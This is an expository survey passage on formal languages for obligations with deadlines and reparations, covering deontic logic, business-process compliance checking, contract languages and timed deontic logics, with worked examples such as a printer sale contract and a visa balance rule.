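# Formal languages for obligations with deadlines and reparations, and how compliance is checked against them

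## Obligations, traces and what it means to check compliance

A formal language for obligations is a notation for stating what a party must do, by when, and what it owes if it fails, precisely enough for a computer to work out whether given conduct complies. Authors have used such languages for statutes, industry codes and commercial contracts. A telephone company may want to know whether its complaint handling can ever break the industry code, and two trading partners may want a program that tracks who owes what to whom. The same questions arise for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, because it can also start a task, miss a deadline and leave something owed.

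### Obligation, prohibition and permission

An obligation binds someone, its bearer, to a situation, an act or a course of action, and is violated if the bearer does not achieve or perform it. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) adopts roughly this definition. A prohibition concerns something the bearer should avoid, and is violated if that thing comes about. Something is permitted if no obligation or prohibition to the contrary holds. Nobody can violate a permission. For example, a buyer who may return a printer but keeps it has done nothing wrong.

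Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, usually takes one of these notions as basic and defines the others from it. Write O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*" and ¬ for "not". Then *p* is forbidden exactly when O¬*p* holds, and permitted exactly when O¬*p* does not hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces versions of this scheme back to Ockham and Leibniz. The scheme is also practical, because a program that treats every prohibition as an obligation to the contrary has only obligations to check. *On compliance of business processes with business contracts* (Governatori, Milosevic and colleagues, 2007) adds the principle that whatever is obligatory is also permitted, and uses it to test whether a contract is consistent, meaning that a party can meet all its obligations without doing anything forbidden. The paper also uses a subscript to show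 who bears an obligation, so O<sub>s</sub>*p* means that *s* is obliged to do *p*.

OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021), a standard for writing legal rules in machine-readable form, distinguishes weak permission from strong permission. An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if a rule explicitly allows it. For example, drivers have weak permission to make U-turns where no rule bans them. If there is a general ban, a "U-turn permitted" sign at a traffic light gives strong permission as an exception.

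Obligations differ from ordinary constraints because they can be violated. A constraint describes what cannot occur, so a system that contains the constraint *A* contains a contradiction if ¬*A* turns out to be true. If a norm requires *A*, however, O*A* and ¬*A* can both be true, and together they describe a violation. Logicians contrast obligation with necessity in the same way, since *p* is true if it is necessary but need not be true if it is obligatory.

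If the programmer of a compliance checker records "Buyer pays by 31 January" as a plain fact and Buyer misses the deadline, the program holds a contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, including that Buyer owes nothing. If the programmer records the clause as an obligation instead, the program can record the violation and derive what Buyer owes because of it. As Governatori stresses, a violation neither makes a business process inconsistent nor forces it to stop, and contracts commonly provide some reparation.

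A standard account of how O*A* and ¬*A* can both be true uses a set of possible worlds, some of which are acceptable from the standpoint of the actual world. *A* is obligatory if it is true in all the acceptable worlds. The actual world need not be one of them, so *A* can be false there. Some people who work on contracts find this unhelpful. Hvitved's 2012 Copenhagen dissertation, *Contract Formalisation and Modular Implementation of Domain-Specific Languages*, reports that Lee, the pioneer of the field, argued that only one world matters for a contract, the actual circumstances in which the parties carry it out. Much later work on compliance shares that outlook, at least in that it examines sequences of events and how each event affects the obligations in force, meaning those that bind their bearers at that moment.

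### Processes, traces and states

A business process model describes the possible sequences in advance. It consists of tasks, and of connectors that fix how the tasks may follow one another. Governatori gives a small example with five tasks, A to E. After A the process takes exactly one of two branches. One branch contains only C. The other begins with B, after which both D and E must happen, in either order. A trace is one possible execution, and this process has three:

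- ⟨A, C⟩
- ⟨A, B, D, E⟩
- ⟨A, B, E, D⟩

Let A be the arrival of an order, C its refusal, B its acceptance, D the delivery of the goods and E the sending of the invoice. A list of tasks does not show how each one changes the world, so the modeller annotates every task with its effects. The checker accumulates these effects along the trace, replacing any earlier effect that conflicts with a new one. The function State(*t*, *n*) gives the resulting set of statements that are true after the *n*th task of trace *t*. The third state of ⟨A, B, D, E⟩ contains "accepted" and "delivered" but not "invoiced", while the third state of ⟨A, B, E, D⟩ contains "accepted" and "invoiced" but not "delivered". Both traces end in the same state, so a checker that examined only the final state could not distinguish them.

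A further rule might forbid the seller to send an invoice before delivering the goods. ⟨A, B, D, E⟩ complies, and so does ⟨A, C⟩, which contains no invoice. ⟨A, B, E, D⟩ does not comply, because the invoice comes before delivery. A process is fully compliant if all its traces comply and partially compliant if at least one does, so this process is only partially compliant. Full compliance is the natural requirement for a design, and Governatori and colleagues state it as the requirement that every execution path allowed by the specification must comply.

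### Design time, run time and audit

A checker can work at design time, at run time or at audit, and what it can establish depends on how much has already happened. At design time nothing has happened, so the checker examines every trace the model allows. In the example, it would find that an invoice can precede delivery, which the designer could fix by putting E after D. At run time the checker has only the events so far. Once it has read ⟨A, B, E⟩, it can report a violation without waiting for delivery. At audit the checker replays a finished log. If an order was processed as ⟨A, B, D, E⟩, the audit finds no violation in it, even though the model allows one.

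Most research has focused on checking compliance at design time. In *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance*, López and Hildebrandt (2024) selected 46 studies from 5,018 search results for close analysis. Most dealt with process design, and few with running processes or finished logs. This emphasis fits their argument for formal methods, which is that such methods examine every possible variation of a process, including those too rare to show up in statistics. Financial fraud, for example, is both rare and costly.

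However, a compliant design guarantees compliant conduct only if the system that runs the process implements the design faithfully. Governatori acknowledges this and considers what can be done without such a system. If the organisation has no process model but its computers log events, the same algorithm can process those events instead of tasks, as they arrive or afterwards. If people carry out the tasks by hand, with some freedom over what they do and when, the method can still supply a blueprint, but monitoring and audit require other methods.

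### Talking about time

The invoice rule contains the word "before", and most duties involve time in some such way. Temporal logic supplies operators for it. Three of them recur in work on compliance:

- *Always p* is true if *p* holds now and at every later moment: "always, the restaurant's licence is on display".
- *Eventually p* is true if *p* holds now or at some later moment: "eventually, the buyer pays".
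- *p until q* is true if *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds at every moment before that: "the complaint stays open until the supplier resolves it".

Under the last definition, "*p* until *q*" is false if *q* never happens. This causes a problem if the invoice rule is written as "no invoice until delivery". On the trace ⟨A, C⟩, the seller refuses the order and never delivers, so the formula is false and the checker would report a violation where there is none. Logicians therefore also use a weaker "until", which is also true if *q* never happens and *p* holds throughout.

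Each of these formulas describes a single course of events, and a logic with only such formulas is called linear-time. A branching-time logic treats the future as a tree, and its formulas can specify whether something happens on every future or only on some. When an order has just arrived, the seller eventually delivers on some futures but not all, because the seller may still refuse. Once the seller accepts, delivery happens on every future. A linear formula can express what it takes for one trace to comply, and compliance is then full if all traces satisfy the formula and partial if some do.

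"Eventually" is a poor way to express an obligation. If Buyer must eventually pay, Buyer can say on any given day that there is still time, so no monitor can detect a violation while the contract runs. Hvitved concludes that every obligation in a contract needs a deadline, so that any failure shows up at a definite time.

### A contract for a printer

Hvitved uses a short sales contract as a test for many different languages. It involves a buyer, a seller and one laser printer, and its five paragraphs come to this:

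1. Seller must deliver the printer to Buyer on or before 1 January 2011.
2. Buyer must accept it and pay €200 in total, on the terms below.
3. Buyer must pay half upon receipt and the remainder within 30 days of delivery.
4. Should the second half not arrive in that time, Buyer owes "an additional fine of 10%", for which the contract allows 14 days.
5. Buyer has 14 days from receipt to return the printer in its original, unopened packaging. Within 7 days thereafter Seller must repay "the total amount".

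Suppose Seller delivers on 1 January. Buyer owes €100 that day and another €100 by 31 January. If Buyer misses the second payment, the fine is due by 14 February. Buyer may return the printer until 15 January. Even this short contract contains a fixed date, several dates that depend on earlier events, a permission that creates a duty for the other side, and a penalty.

It also leaves at least two things unsettled. One is whether Buyer still owes the late half once the fine is paid. Paragraph 4 mentions only the fine. If the fine takes the place of the late payment, and is 10% of the half, a Buyer who pays late gets a €200 printer for €110, which can hardly be what the parties meant. If the late half remains due alongside the fine, the total is €210, but the contract gives no new date for the overdue €100. Most of Hvitved's own encodings avoid the difficulty by merging the two sums into a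 single payment of €110, due within 44 days of delivery. His version in the Business Contract Language, an earlier notation for monitoring contracts, has a separate penalty payment instead, and contains no rule about what becomes of the late half. (The base for the 10% is open too. Hvitved takes it to be half the price.)

The other question is what a return does to the remaining payment. Suppose Buyer has paid the first €100 and sends the printer back on 10 January. "The total amount" might mean the €100 that Seller has received or the full price of €200, and nothing in the text cancels the instalment due on 31 January. The encodings differ here too. In the one that follows Lee's method, Seller refunds €100 and the second instalment stays due, so a Buyer who meets every obligation ends up €100 poorer and without a printer. In CSL, the language that Hvitved and two co-authors designed, the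 second instalment also stays due, but Seller refunds €200. The sums cancel out once everyone has paid, though Buyer must still pay the instalment after returning the printer. Hvitved remarks that the CSL version "disambiguates the informal contract", and that another specification could settle it differently. A formal language forces its user to choose a reading, but no checker can determine whether the parties agreed to it.

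### Where the languages came from

Deontic logic is the oldest source of formal languages for obligations. Ernst Mally published a symbolic system in 1926, but the subject became an established branch of logic only with G. H. von Wright's work in 1951. Its benchmark system, standard deontic logic, has an operator for obligation but none for time.

Computer scientists took a different approach. In 1986 Sergot and colleagues encoded parts of the British Nationality Act as rules in the programming language Prolog. López and Hildebrandt treat this encoding as the baseline for formal reasoning about laws. In the late 1980s, Lee modelled an electronic contract as a set of states, with transitions that fire when a party acts or lets a deadline pass.

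Many contract languages appeared in the 2000s. Some of their designers started from deontic operators, others from database triggers, finite state machines or functional programming. Hvitved compared eight approaches against sixteen requirements, including deadlines, reparation clauses and the ability to say who is to blame, and found that none met them all. He was more surprised that most lacked a formal semantics, an exact account of what their expressions mean. This is a serious defect in a language for binding agreements, because two parties could accept the same formula and still disagree about what it required.

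Corporate scandals such as Enron, and legislation passed in the same years, gave companies a reason to check their own procedures. Governatori and colleagues compared business processes with contracts written in their Formal Contract Language, which combines deontic operators with a way to state what follows a violation. Frameworks for process compliance appeared in the research literature from the second half of the 2000s. Later work produced a set of tools based on DCR graphs, a notation for processes governed by rules. López and Hildebrandt describe these tools as widely used in Danish government.

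Most recently, formal languages have been applied to legislation itself. LegalRuleML, an OASIS standard since August 2021, is a common format for exchanging legal rules between systems. A European Commission document (2024) applies it to a recurring provision in EU legislation that creates an obligation to present a legislative proposal if amendments are necessary, and a justification if they are not. The standard does not specify what kinds of obligation there are, but rule authors can link to a definition given elsewhere.

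## How long an obligation binds and what fulfils it

Finding the violations in a trace requires knowing when each obligation binds its bearer and what fulfils it. Legal texts often leave this implicit. Governatori makes it explicit with four questions. The first is whether the obligation binds at a single moment or over a stretch of the trace. If it binds over a stretch, the second is whether its content must hold throughout or at least once. If once is enough, the third is whether it counts if the bearer acted before the obligation came into force. The fourth is whether the obligation remains in force after it is violated. The answers determine the kind of obligation, and each kind has its own test for violation.

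### The tests for violation

The tests compare State(*t*, *n*), the set of statements true after the *n*th task of trace *t*, with Force(*t*, *n*), the set of obligations in force at that task. Force(*t*, *n*) lists each obligation by its content, so the same symbol can belong to both sets. Let *o* be "the supplier has acknowledged the complaint". If *o* is in Force(*t*, 3) but not in State(*t*, 3), the supplier owes an acknowledgement at the third task and has not given one. Whether that is already a violation depends on the kind of obligation.

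A punctual obligation is in force at one task *n*, but not at the task before or after. The bearer violates it if *o* is not in State(*t*, *n*). Governatori's example comes from Australia's 2012 consumer protection code for telecommunications, under which a supplier must acknowledge a complaint "immediately" if the customer makes it in person or by telephone. The supplier has to do this while taking the complaint and cannot comply at a later task.

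Other obligations are in force over a stretch of tasks, from *n* to some later task *m*. The tests for them differ in which states count:

| Kind | The bearer violates it if |
|---|---|
| Achievement, non-preemptive | *o* is in none of the states from *n* to *m* |
| Achievement, preemptive | *o* is in none of the states up to *m*, including those before *n* |
| Maintenance | *o* is missing from at least one state from *n* to *m* |

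The same code gives a supplier two working days to acknowledge an emailed complaint. This is an achievement obligation, because one acknowledgement at any time in those two days is enough. It is non-preemptive, because nobody can acknowledge a complaint before receiving it. Since *n* and *m* count tasks, not days, the modeller has to work out which task is the last to fall within that period.

Governatori's example of a preemptive obligation comes from Australia's Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006. Unless a more specific rule applies, the Act requires a movement of physical currency to be reported at any time before it takes place. He treats the obligation as in force when the transaction occurs, so an earlier report has to count. However, the test is looser than the Act, because if the obligation comes into force with the movement, *m* falls later, and a report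 filed just after the money moved would also pass. To match the Act, the modeller has to end the obligation before the movement.

The maintenance example also comes from the telecommunications code. A supplier must not take credit management action over a disputed amount while it knows that the customer's complaint is unresolved and under investigation. The obligation's content, that no such action occurs, must hold in every state until the complaint is closed. Maintenance obligations often express prohibitions this way.

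The tests check whether *o* is absent from the state, not whether its opposite is present. This can cause false violations, because the modeller's annotations describe the world only in part. If no annotation mentions credit action, then "no credit action" is missing from every state, and the test reports a violation even if the supplier has taken no such action. The modeller can prevent this by adding "no credit action" to the effects of the first task, since an effect stays in the state until a later one contradicts it.

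An obligation that remains in force after its violation is perdurant. The telecommunications code sets two time limits and also contains a general requirement to acknowledge complaints. A supplier that misses a time limit violates the code and must still acknowledge the complaint, in addition to any penalty. Governatori explains perdurant obligations in terms of a deadline, but his formal definition does not contain one. Under that definition, the obligation is violated if there is a task strictly between *n* and *m* by which *o* has not yet been true. Suppose the obligation is in force from task 3 to task 8, the deadline is task 6, and the supplier acknowledges the complaint at task 5. The acknowledgement is on time, but the definition yields a violation because *o* was still false at task 4. Adding an explicit deadline, *d*, fixes this. The bearer then violates a non-preemptive perdurant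 obligation if *o* is in none of the states from *n* to *d*, and the obligation stays in force until *m*.

All the kinds of obligation that last for more than one task satisfy the same conditions on Force, so Force alone does not determine which test a program should apply. The author of a rule has to specify the kind of obligation. In Governatori's rule language, for example, the label [OM] marks a maintenance obligation, and [OANPNP] marks an achievement obligation that is neither preemptive nor perdurant.

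### One trace under five rules

Suppose a visa applicant must have €5,000 in a bank account, and the application goes through eight tasks:

1. The applicant opens an empty account.
2. A relative transfers €5,000 into it.
3. The applicant files the application, and the fee comes out of the account.
4. The visa office confirms receipt.
5. The applicant attends an interview.
6. The visa office completes its assessment.
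7. The applicant's salary arrives and brings the balance above €5,000.
8. The visa office archives the file.

Let *o* be "the account holds at least €5,000". *o* is true after tasks 2, 7 and 8, and false after the others. The obligation is in force from task 3 to task 6 in all but two versions. The punctual version is in force only at task 3, and the perdurant version, with its deadline at task 6, lasts until task 8. In the last column of the table, everything is the same except that the relative tops up the account during task 5, so *o* is true from then on.

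| Rule | Kind | Original trace | With a top-up at task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have €5,000 when you apply | Punctual | Violated at 3 | Violated at 3 |
| Have had €5,000 at some time by the end of the assessment | Achievement, preemptive | Fulfilled at 2 | Fulfilled at 2 |
| Have €5,000 at some time during the assessment | Achievement, non-preemptive | Violated at 6 | Fulfilled at 5 |
| Keep €5,000 throughout the assessment | Maintenance | Violated at 3 | Violated at 3 |
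| Have €5,000 at some time during the assessment, or else provide it late | Perdurant, non-preemptive | Violated at 6, fulfilled late at 7 | Fulfilled at 5 |

The kind of obligation also affects how early a monitor can report a violation. In the original trace, the applicant violates the maintenance rule as soon as the fee leaves the account, but can still meet the non-preemptive achievement rule until task 6.

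The preemptive and non-preemptive rules give different verdicts only because the fee brought the balance down. If the €5,000 had stayed in the account, *o* would have been in every state from task 2 onwards, and the early transfer would have fulfilled both kinds of obligation. This result is reasonable for a bank balance, but not for a fine. Once "fine paid" enters the state it stays there, so an old payment would count as paying a new fine, even if the modeller marked the new one as non-preemptive. To avoid this, the modeller must either give each fine its own content or make each new fine reset the state to "fine not paid".

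### What happens after a deadline

Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues had earlier proposed a typology of deadlines in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (2007). Logicians had already studied what it means to have to do something before a deadline, but had mostly not addressed what happens after the deadline passes. A customer who misses the due date for a bill still has to pay it, but a baker who fails to deliver a cake in time for a wedding no longer has to deliver it, because the guests have no more use for it.

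The typology has four parameters: whether the rule creates an obligation or a permission, whether it concerns achievement or maintenance, whether it carries an explicit sanction, and whether it persists after the deadline. These give sixteen combinations, of which nine make sense:

| Example | Operator | Content | Sanction | Persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice within 30 days, or pay a fine as well | Obligation | Achievement | Yes | Yes |
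| Deliver a wedding cake before the wedding, or lose the payment | Obligation | Achievement | Yes | No |
| Pay an invoice within 30 days | Obligation | Achievement | No | Yes |
| Arrive before dinner, as a guest | Obligation | Achievement | No | No |
| Return a product within 30 days, if you wish | Permission | Achievement | No | No |
| Keep a positive balance for 30 days, or have the account blocked | Obligation | Maintenance | Yes | No |
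| Keep a positive balance for 30 days | Obligation | Maintenance | No | No |
| Be overdrawn for up to 30 days, then pay 10% interest | Permission | Maintenance | Yes | No |
| Be overdrawn for up to 30 days | Permission | Maintenance | No | No |

The other seven fail for one of two reasons. Nobody can violate a permission to achieve something, so it cannot carry a sanction. A permission or a maintenance obligation ends, by definition, at its deadline, so it cannot persist after that.

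A customer who may return a product within 30 days has only a permission that expires, although people often say that the customer "must" return it by then. Governatori and colleagues trace this "must" to practical reasoning. A customer who wants to return the product must do so within the 30 days because there is no later opportunity, just as a traveller who wants to reach Rome must catch the last train at 22:05.

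Each type comes with templates for defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold unless a stronger rule defeats them. For the invoice the rules work as follows:

- When the customer receives the invoice, an obligation to pay begins, with no end date.
- When the customer pays, the obligation ends at the next instant.
- If the obligation is still in force 31 days after receipt, there is a violation.
- If there is a violation, an obligation to pay a fine begins.

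Suppose the invoice arrives on day 0. If the customer pays on day 20, the obligation ends on day 21 and there is no violation on day 31. If the customer does not pay, both the original payment and the fine are due from day 31. For the wedding cake, the first rule instead ends the obligation at the wedding.

These rules separate the deadline from the end of the obligation, which the 2014 definition of a perdurant obligation does not do. But they do not set a new date for the late payment, so after day 31 the customer can postpone it indefinitely without committing a second violation. Like Hvitved, the computer scientist Broersen argues that achievement obligations in general need a deadline.

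The 2007 rules also differ from the 2014 tests when information is missing. Under the 2007 rules, a customer violates the maintenance rule only if the program can establish that the balance was not positive. Under the 2014 test, the customer violates it whenever the state does not contain "positive". An incomplete record can therefore produce a violation under the 2014 test but not under the 2007 rules.

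Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement*, applied the typology to a contract for a yacht berth. They found achievement obligations, such as the renter's duty to pay within 10 weekdays of the invoice, and maintenance obligations, such as the marina's duty to keep other yachts out of the berth from April to November. The contract did not test the whole typology, because they found no achievement obligations that lapse at the deadline and no positive permissions. Some clauses, including the one that renews the contract unless a party withdraws, had several possible translations with different legal meanings. A smaller difficulty was that the formal payment rule gives a violation 11 time units after the invoice, which is correct only if the clock skips weekends, whereas the rule about the berth uses ordinary dates.

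### Is the classification exhaustive?

Governatori describes his 2014 classification as exhaustive. This is true in the limited sense that every obligation must fit one of the two possible answers to each of his questions. But the claim is useful only if the questions cover everything that affects compliance, and several ordinary duties suggest that they do not.

There is no suitable test for a maintenance obligation that is perdurant, meaning that it survives its violation. For example, a supplier that takes credit action in the first week of an open complaint violates a maintenance obligation, but presumably must still refrain from such action in the second week. The test for perdurant obligations checks whether the content has been true at least once, and the rule language distinguishes perdurant from non-perdurant only for achievement obligations. The 2007 typology does not cover this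 case either, because it classifies obligations by whether they persist after their deadline, and a bearer can violate a maintenance obligation long before then.

Periodic duties raise a different problem. Hvitved gives the example of a lease under which the tenant pays €1,000 on the 7th of each month, for six months and then until someone gives notice. This is most naturally read as a series of obligations, one for each month, each of which fits the classification. It is not a single achievement obligation, because one payment is not enough, or a single maintenance obligation, because the tenant does not pay continuously. But Force is a set, so it cannot contain "rent paid" twice. If the tenant misses January's rent and February's falls due, the two debts look like one. The months therefore need separate labels and a further rule to generate them.

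Hvitved's own language, CSL, generates recurring duties with a template that creates one month's duties and then calls itself for the next month. In another of his contracts, a customer can place several orders for printers, and each order has a number to distinguish identical payments. Labels alone would not be enough for his instalment sale, because the buyer owes 10% interest on the remaining balance and the amount due each month therefore depends on earlier payments.

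A duty may also lapse because fulfilling it has become impossible or pointless. In the typology, the late baker's obligation ends at the wedding with a violation. If the couple call off the wedding a week earlier, the obligation should end without a violation, but the typology has no type for this. Its rules allow any event to serve as a deadline, but if the modeller chose the cancellation, the baker would be in violation at that moment. The baker would also be in violation under the 2014 test, because an achievement obligation that goes out of force unfulfilled counts as violated, whatever the reason it ended.

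The printer contract shows that this matters even when everyone keeps to the agreement. Its text leaves open whether returning the printer cancels the second instalment; suppose the parties intend that it does. Buyer owes the second €100 from delivery on 1 January and returns the printer on 10 January, which ends the obligation. No state in that period contains "second half paid", so the test reports a violation even though Buyer has only used a right under the contract.

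One fix is to change the obligation's content to "second half paid, or printer returned within 14 days". The tests then give the right answer, but the modeller has to foresee every event that could cancel the duty and write it into the content. If Buyer returns the printer, the record would also show that Buyer fulfilled the obligation, although it would be more accurate to say the obligation had ceased.

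The other fix is a separate rule that cancels the obligation. This works with the 2007 rules because an achievement obligation produces a violation only if it is still in force at the deadline. Governatori and colleagues use such a rule in the cake example, where late delivery ends the customer's obligation to pay. The cancelling rule must take priority over the rule that created the obligation. The 2014 language can also terminate and remove obligations, but its tests for violation use only the sets Force and State, neither of which records why an obligation ended. A checker that uses those tests needs a separate record of cancellations to distinguish a cancelled obligation from a missed one.

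## What it means to be obliged before a deadline

The tests for violation take a trace and look up the task at which the deadline falls. Someone who has to decide what to do today has no trace yet, only a range of possible futures, and for that person "you must pay before Friday" is ambiguous. Broersen, Dignum, Dignum and Meyer (2004), in *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines*, separate three readings:

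- The debtor has a duty now, and its content is to pay at some moment before Friday.
- The debtor has a duty to pay, and this duty persists until Friday.
- Both are true: the debtor must pay before Friday, and the duty persists until then.

A sequel, *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL* (Broersen 2006), distinguishes a duty's validity time, when it binds, from its reference time, when the bearer has to act. In these terms, the first reading concerns a duty that is valid now and refers to the future, while the second concerns how long the duty stays valid.

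### The deadline operator

The 2004 paper writes O(ρ ≤ δ) for "the bearer must achieve ρ before δ", where ρ is the goal and δ the deadline. The definition uses a branching-time logic, in which E means "on at least one future", U means "until" and ∧ means "and". A special statement, Viol, is true at the moments when a violation occurs:

O(ρ ≤ δ) = ¬E(¬ρ U (δ ∧ ¬Viol))

In every possible future where δ arrives and the bearer has still not achieved ρ, a violation occurs at that moment. This "until" is slightly stricter than the one defined earlier because ¬ρ must also hold at the moment δ arrives, so achieving ρ exactly at the deadline is soon enough.

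Suppose a seller has received an order and may deliver early, at the last moment or not at all:

```
              ┌─ s1: delivered ─── s3: deadline
s0: ordered ──┤
              │                  ┌─ s4: delivered, deadline
              └─ s2: waiting ────┤
                                 └─ s5: deadline, Viol
```

The seller has the duty at s0 if no future from s0 breaks the rule. The future through s1 contains a delivery before the deadline, and the one that ends in s4 contains a delivery at the deadline. The one that ends in s5 contains no delivery but contains a violation. None of them breaks the rule, so the seller has the duty at s0. If the modeller removes Viol from s5, the seller can let the deadline pass without a violation, and the duty disappears.

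The operator is based on the first reading, but that reading implies persistence, so the result is close to the third. If the duty holds at s0 and the seller has delivered nothing by s2, the duty still holds at s2, because any future that breaks the rule from s2 would also break it from s0.

The drawback of this persistence is that a duty somebody may later waive does not fit the definition, unless the modeller adds the waiver to ρ as another way to comply. Suppose the buyer might release the seller at s2, so that one more future reaches the deadline with no delivery and no violation. The formula is then false at s0, so the seller never had the duty.

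### What follows from a duty with a deadline

Some consequences of the definition match ordinary reasoning. If the seller must deliver a printer and a cable before the deadline, the seller must deliver a printer by then, because any future in which the seller doesn't deliver a printer is also one in which the seller doesn't deliver both. But by the same reasoning, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, a counterintuitive result that logicians call Ross's paradox.

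Under the deadline operator, two duties with the same deadline can be fulfilled at different times. If an inspector must be in the Rome office and in the Paris office at some time before June, the inspector can visit them in turn, and no duty to be in both at once follows. Standard deontic logic would combine the two duties into a duty to be in both offices at once, which is impossible. In Broersen's version, two duties do combine if both fall due at the present moment, because there is no time to fulfill them in turn.

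If a seller must pack the goods before dispatching them, and must dispatch them before 1 January, one would also expect the seller to have a duty to pack them before 1 January. Whether this chained duty follows depends on how long Viol stays true. Suppose the seller dispatches unpacked goods on 28 December. This violates the first duty on that day but meets the second. If Viol is true only at the moment of the violation, it is false on 1 January and the chained duty does not follow. The chained duty does follow if Viol stays true once it has become true. Broersen, whose penalties need to hold only at the deadline, lists the chained formula as invalid.

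### Duties to do what one has already done

The definition has an unwanted consequence, which is that if ρ is true now, then O(ρ ≤ δ) is true for every δ. In the tree without Viol at s5, the seller is free not to deliver. At s1 the seller has just delivered, so every future from s1 includes a delivery and none can break the rule. Delivery therefore counts as obligatory at s1, even though the seller delivered voluntarily.

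The 2004 paper traces this to a definition that covers only how a bearer can fail, and proposes adding conditions for success. One way to write this is to use a second marker, Succ, and also require that no future reaches ρ before δ without Succ. A voluntary delivery carries no Succ, so the formula is now false at s1. This blocks the inference in general, but the modeller must mark in advance which deliveries discharge a duty. The problem can also return if all duties share one marker. If a seller makes a voluntary delivery at the moment of paying a tax bill, the payment would make Succ true at that moment.

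Broersen's sequel returns to a definition in terms of failure alone, which brings back the unwanted inference. The new operator, O<sub>A</sub>(ρ ≤ δ : ξ), includes the bearers A and a specific penalty ξ. It holds when A have no strategy for reaching δ without either achieving ρ first or suffering ξ. To remove the inference, Broersen defines "deliberate" obligations, which also require that A have some strategy for reaching δ without achieving ρ. Once the seller has delivered, no such strategy exists, so the delivery does not count as obligatory.

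This repair works, but it means that someone who cannot fail has no deliberate obligation. A buyer whose bank will make a payment that the buyer cannot stop therefore has no duty to pay. Broersen accepts this because such a duty makes no difference to what an agent should decide, but a creditor or an auditor would still want the debt on record. The packing example is also a counterexample to Broersen's claim that deliberate obligations form chains. The seller can dispatch unpacked goods and can let 1 January pass without dispatching, so both duties are deliberate. Yet a seller who pays the first penalty on 28 December suffers none on 1 January.

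### Events and clocks

The deadline δ can be any condition. Broersen's example is the Dutch traffic rule that drivers must indicate before they turn, which a driver who never turns does not break. Broersen calls this a temporal order obligation and reserves the term "deadline" for a condition that the bearer cannot put off forever, such as a clock time. The formula D(δ, *n*) states that, on every future, δ will be true after exactly *n* steps and at no other time. Adding this formula to the duty makes δ a deadline in Broersen's sense.

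Chircop, Pace and Schneider, in *An Automata-Based Formalism for Normative Documents with Real-Time*, observe that many deontic logics handle only the order of events, and that logics for their timing are recent. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, include real time from the start and write a norm as a triple of a trigger, a goal and the time allowed. The norm (paid, receipt sent, 1) gives a seller one day to send a receipt, so if the buyer pays on day 4, the receipt is due by day 5. Time in the model must eventually pass every point, because otherwise the steps could fall at 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on without ever reaching day 1.

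A deadline counted from a trigger, unlike a fixed date, may change if the trigger occurs again. Suppose everyone must leave a building within 10 minutes of an alarm. If the alarm keeps ringing, people do not get a new 10 minutes at every moment. But if a loudspeaker announcement gives everyone 10 minutes to leave and is repeated two minutes later, the deadline is arguably extended by two minutes. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk therefore let the modeller specify which norms block later ones and which cancel earlier ones. The alarm norm blocks later applications of itself, and the announcement norm cancels its own earlier application. They also require every chain of postponements to end, since an announcement repeated forever would set no deadline.

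In this system a duty does not arise if its goal is already true, and it ends as soon as the goal becomes true. What the bearer has already achieved is therefore never obligatory, which is the reverse of the 2004 result. The system stores each duty with its due date, so someone who receives a second €50 fine before the first is due has two entries with different dates. However, the rule that ends a duty removes every entry with the same goal, whatever its date. If both goals are "€50 paid", one payment clears both fines, so the fines need separate labels here too.

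*Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider, 2021) instead attaches an interval to each duty, which sets both when the bearer may start and the deadline. In the paper's example, a customer must collect a parcel at home between three and five days after ordering it. A customer who misses the delivery gets a notice and must then collect the parcel from the post office within seven days. After collecting it, the customer may return the goods within 30 days.

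A violation occurs at the end of the interval. A customer who is never at home violates the first duty on day 5. If the notice also arrives on day 5, the customer has until day 12 to collect the parcel, so collecting it on day 18 is too late. A customer who collects the parcel at home on day 3 can return it until day 33. Sending it back on day 37 violates no duty but does not count as using the right to return it.

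This precision limits what the logic can express. Its language has no negation or "and", and only one action can happen at each time step. It therefore cannot express a duty to act at the same moment as the event that triggers the duty, such as the telephone company's duty to acknowledge a complaint while taking the call.

### Deadlines as rules that repeat

*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) returns to events. Its logic, DeoTEL, builds on answer set programming, in which a program consists of rules and a solver searches for the sets of statements that the rules justify. DeoTEL defines a duty using a "repeater" rather than a formula about the future. A repeater is a statement that carries over from each moment to the next until a stopping condition occurs or another rule cancels it.

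For a duty to maintain something, the repeater asserts the duty again at every moment until the deadline. For a duty to achieve something by a deadline, it asserts the duty only once, when the goal is achieved or the deadline arrives, whichever comes first. The solver can then record the duty as fulfilled or violated.

In their main example, someone who tests positive while in quarantine must report it before testing negative. Suppose a person tests positive on day 1 and negative on day 6. If they report on day 4, the duty appears on day 4 and counts as fulfilled. If they still haven't reported on day 6, it appears on day 6 and counts as violated. If the lockdown ends on day 5, a further rule cancels the repeater and the duty never appears, so the solver records neither a fulfilment nor a violation. This handles the waiver, which the 2004 operator could not express. It also handles the called-off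 wedding, which Governatori's tests would count against the baker.

The repeater also avoids creating duties that nobody stated. A report creates no duty unless a rule has started the repeater, so doing something never makes it obligatory. Soldà and colleagues object to logics in which a duty to pay by January implies a duty to pay by every later date, because a single payment would then fulfil countless duties and nobody could count how many a party had met or missed. The drawback is that DeoTEL doesn't derive some duties that a user might want, such as those that form a chain.

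Repeated duties remain difficult. In another of their rules, a person who breaks quarantine must pay a fine by the end of the month. Breaking it on three successive days starts the same repeater three times, but the repeater is a single statement, so the person owes only one fine. The program also treats "the end of the month" as an event and needs separate rules to specify when it occurs. Deciding whether a DeoTEL theory has a model is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the theory. A restricted form that covers all the paper's examples needs only polynomial memory. Soldà and colleagues show how to translate their rules for an existing solver, but had not yet built the implementation.

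The printer contract's second instalment, due within 30 days of delivery, shows how the notations differ:

- In Broersen's logic, the duty at the moment of delivery is O<sub>Buyer</sub>(paid ≤ *day30* : *penalty*), together with D(*day30*, 30).
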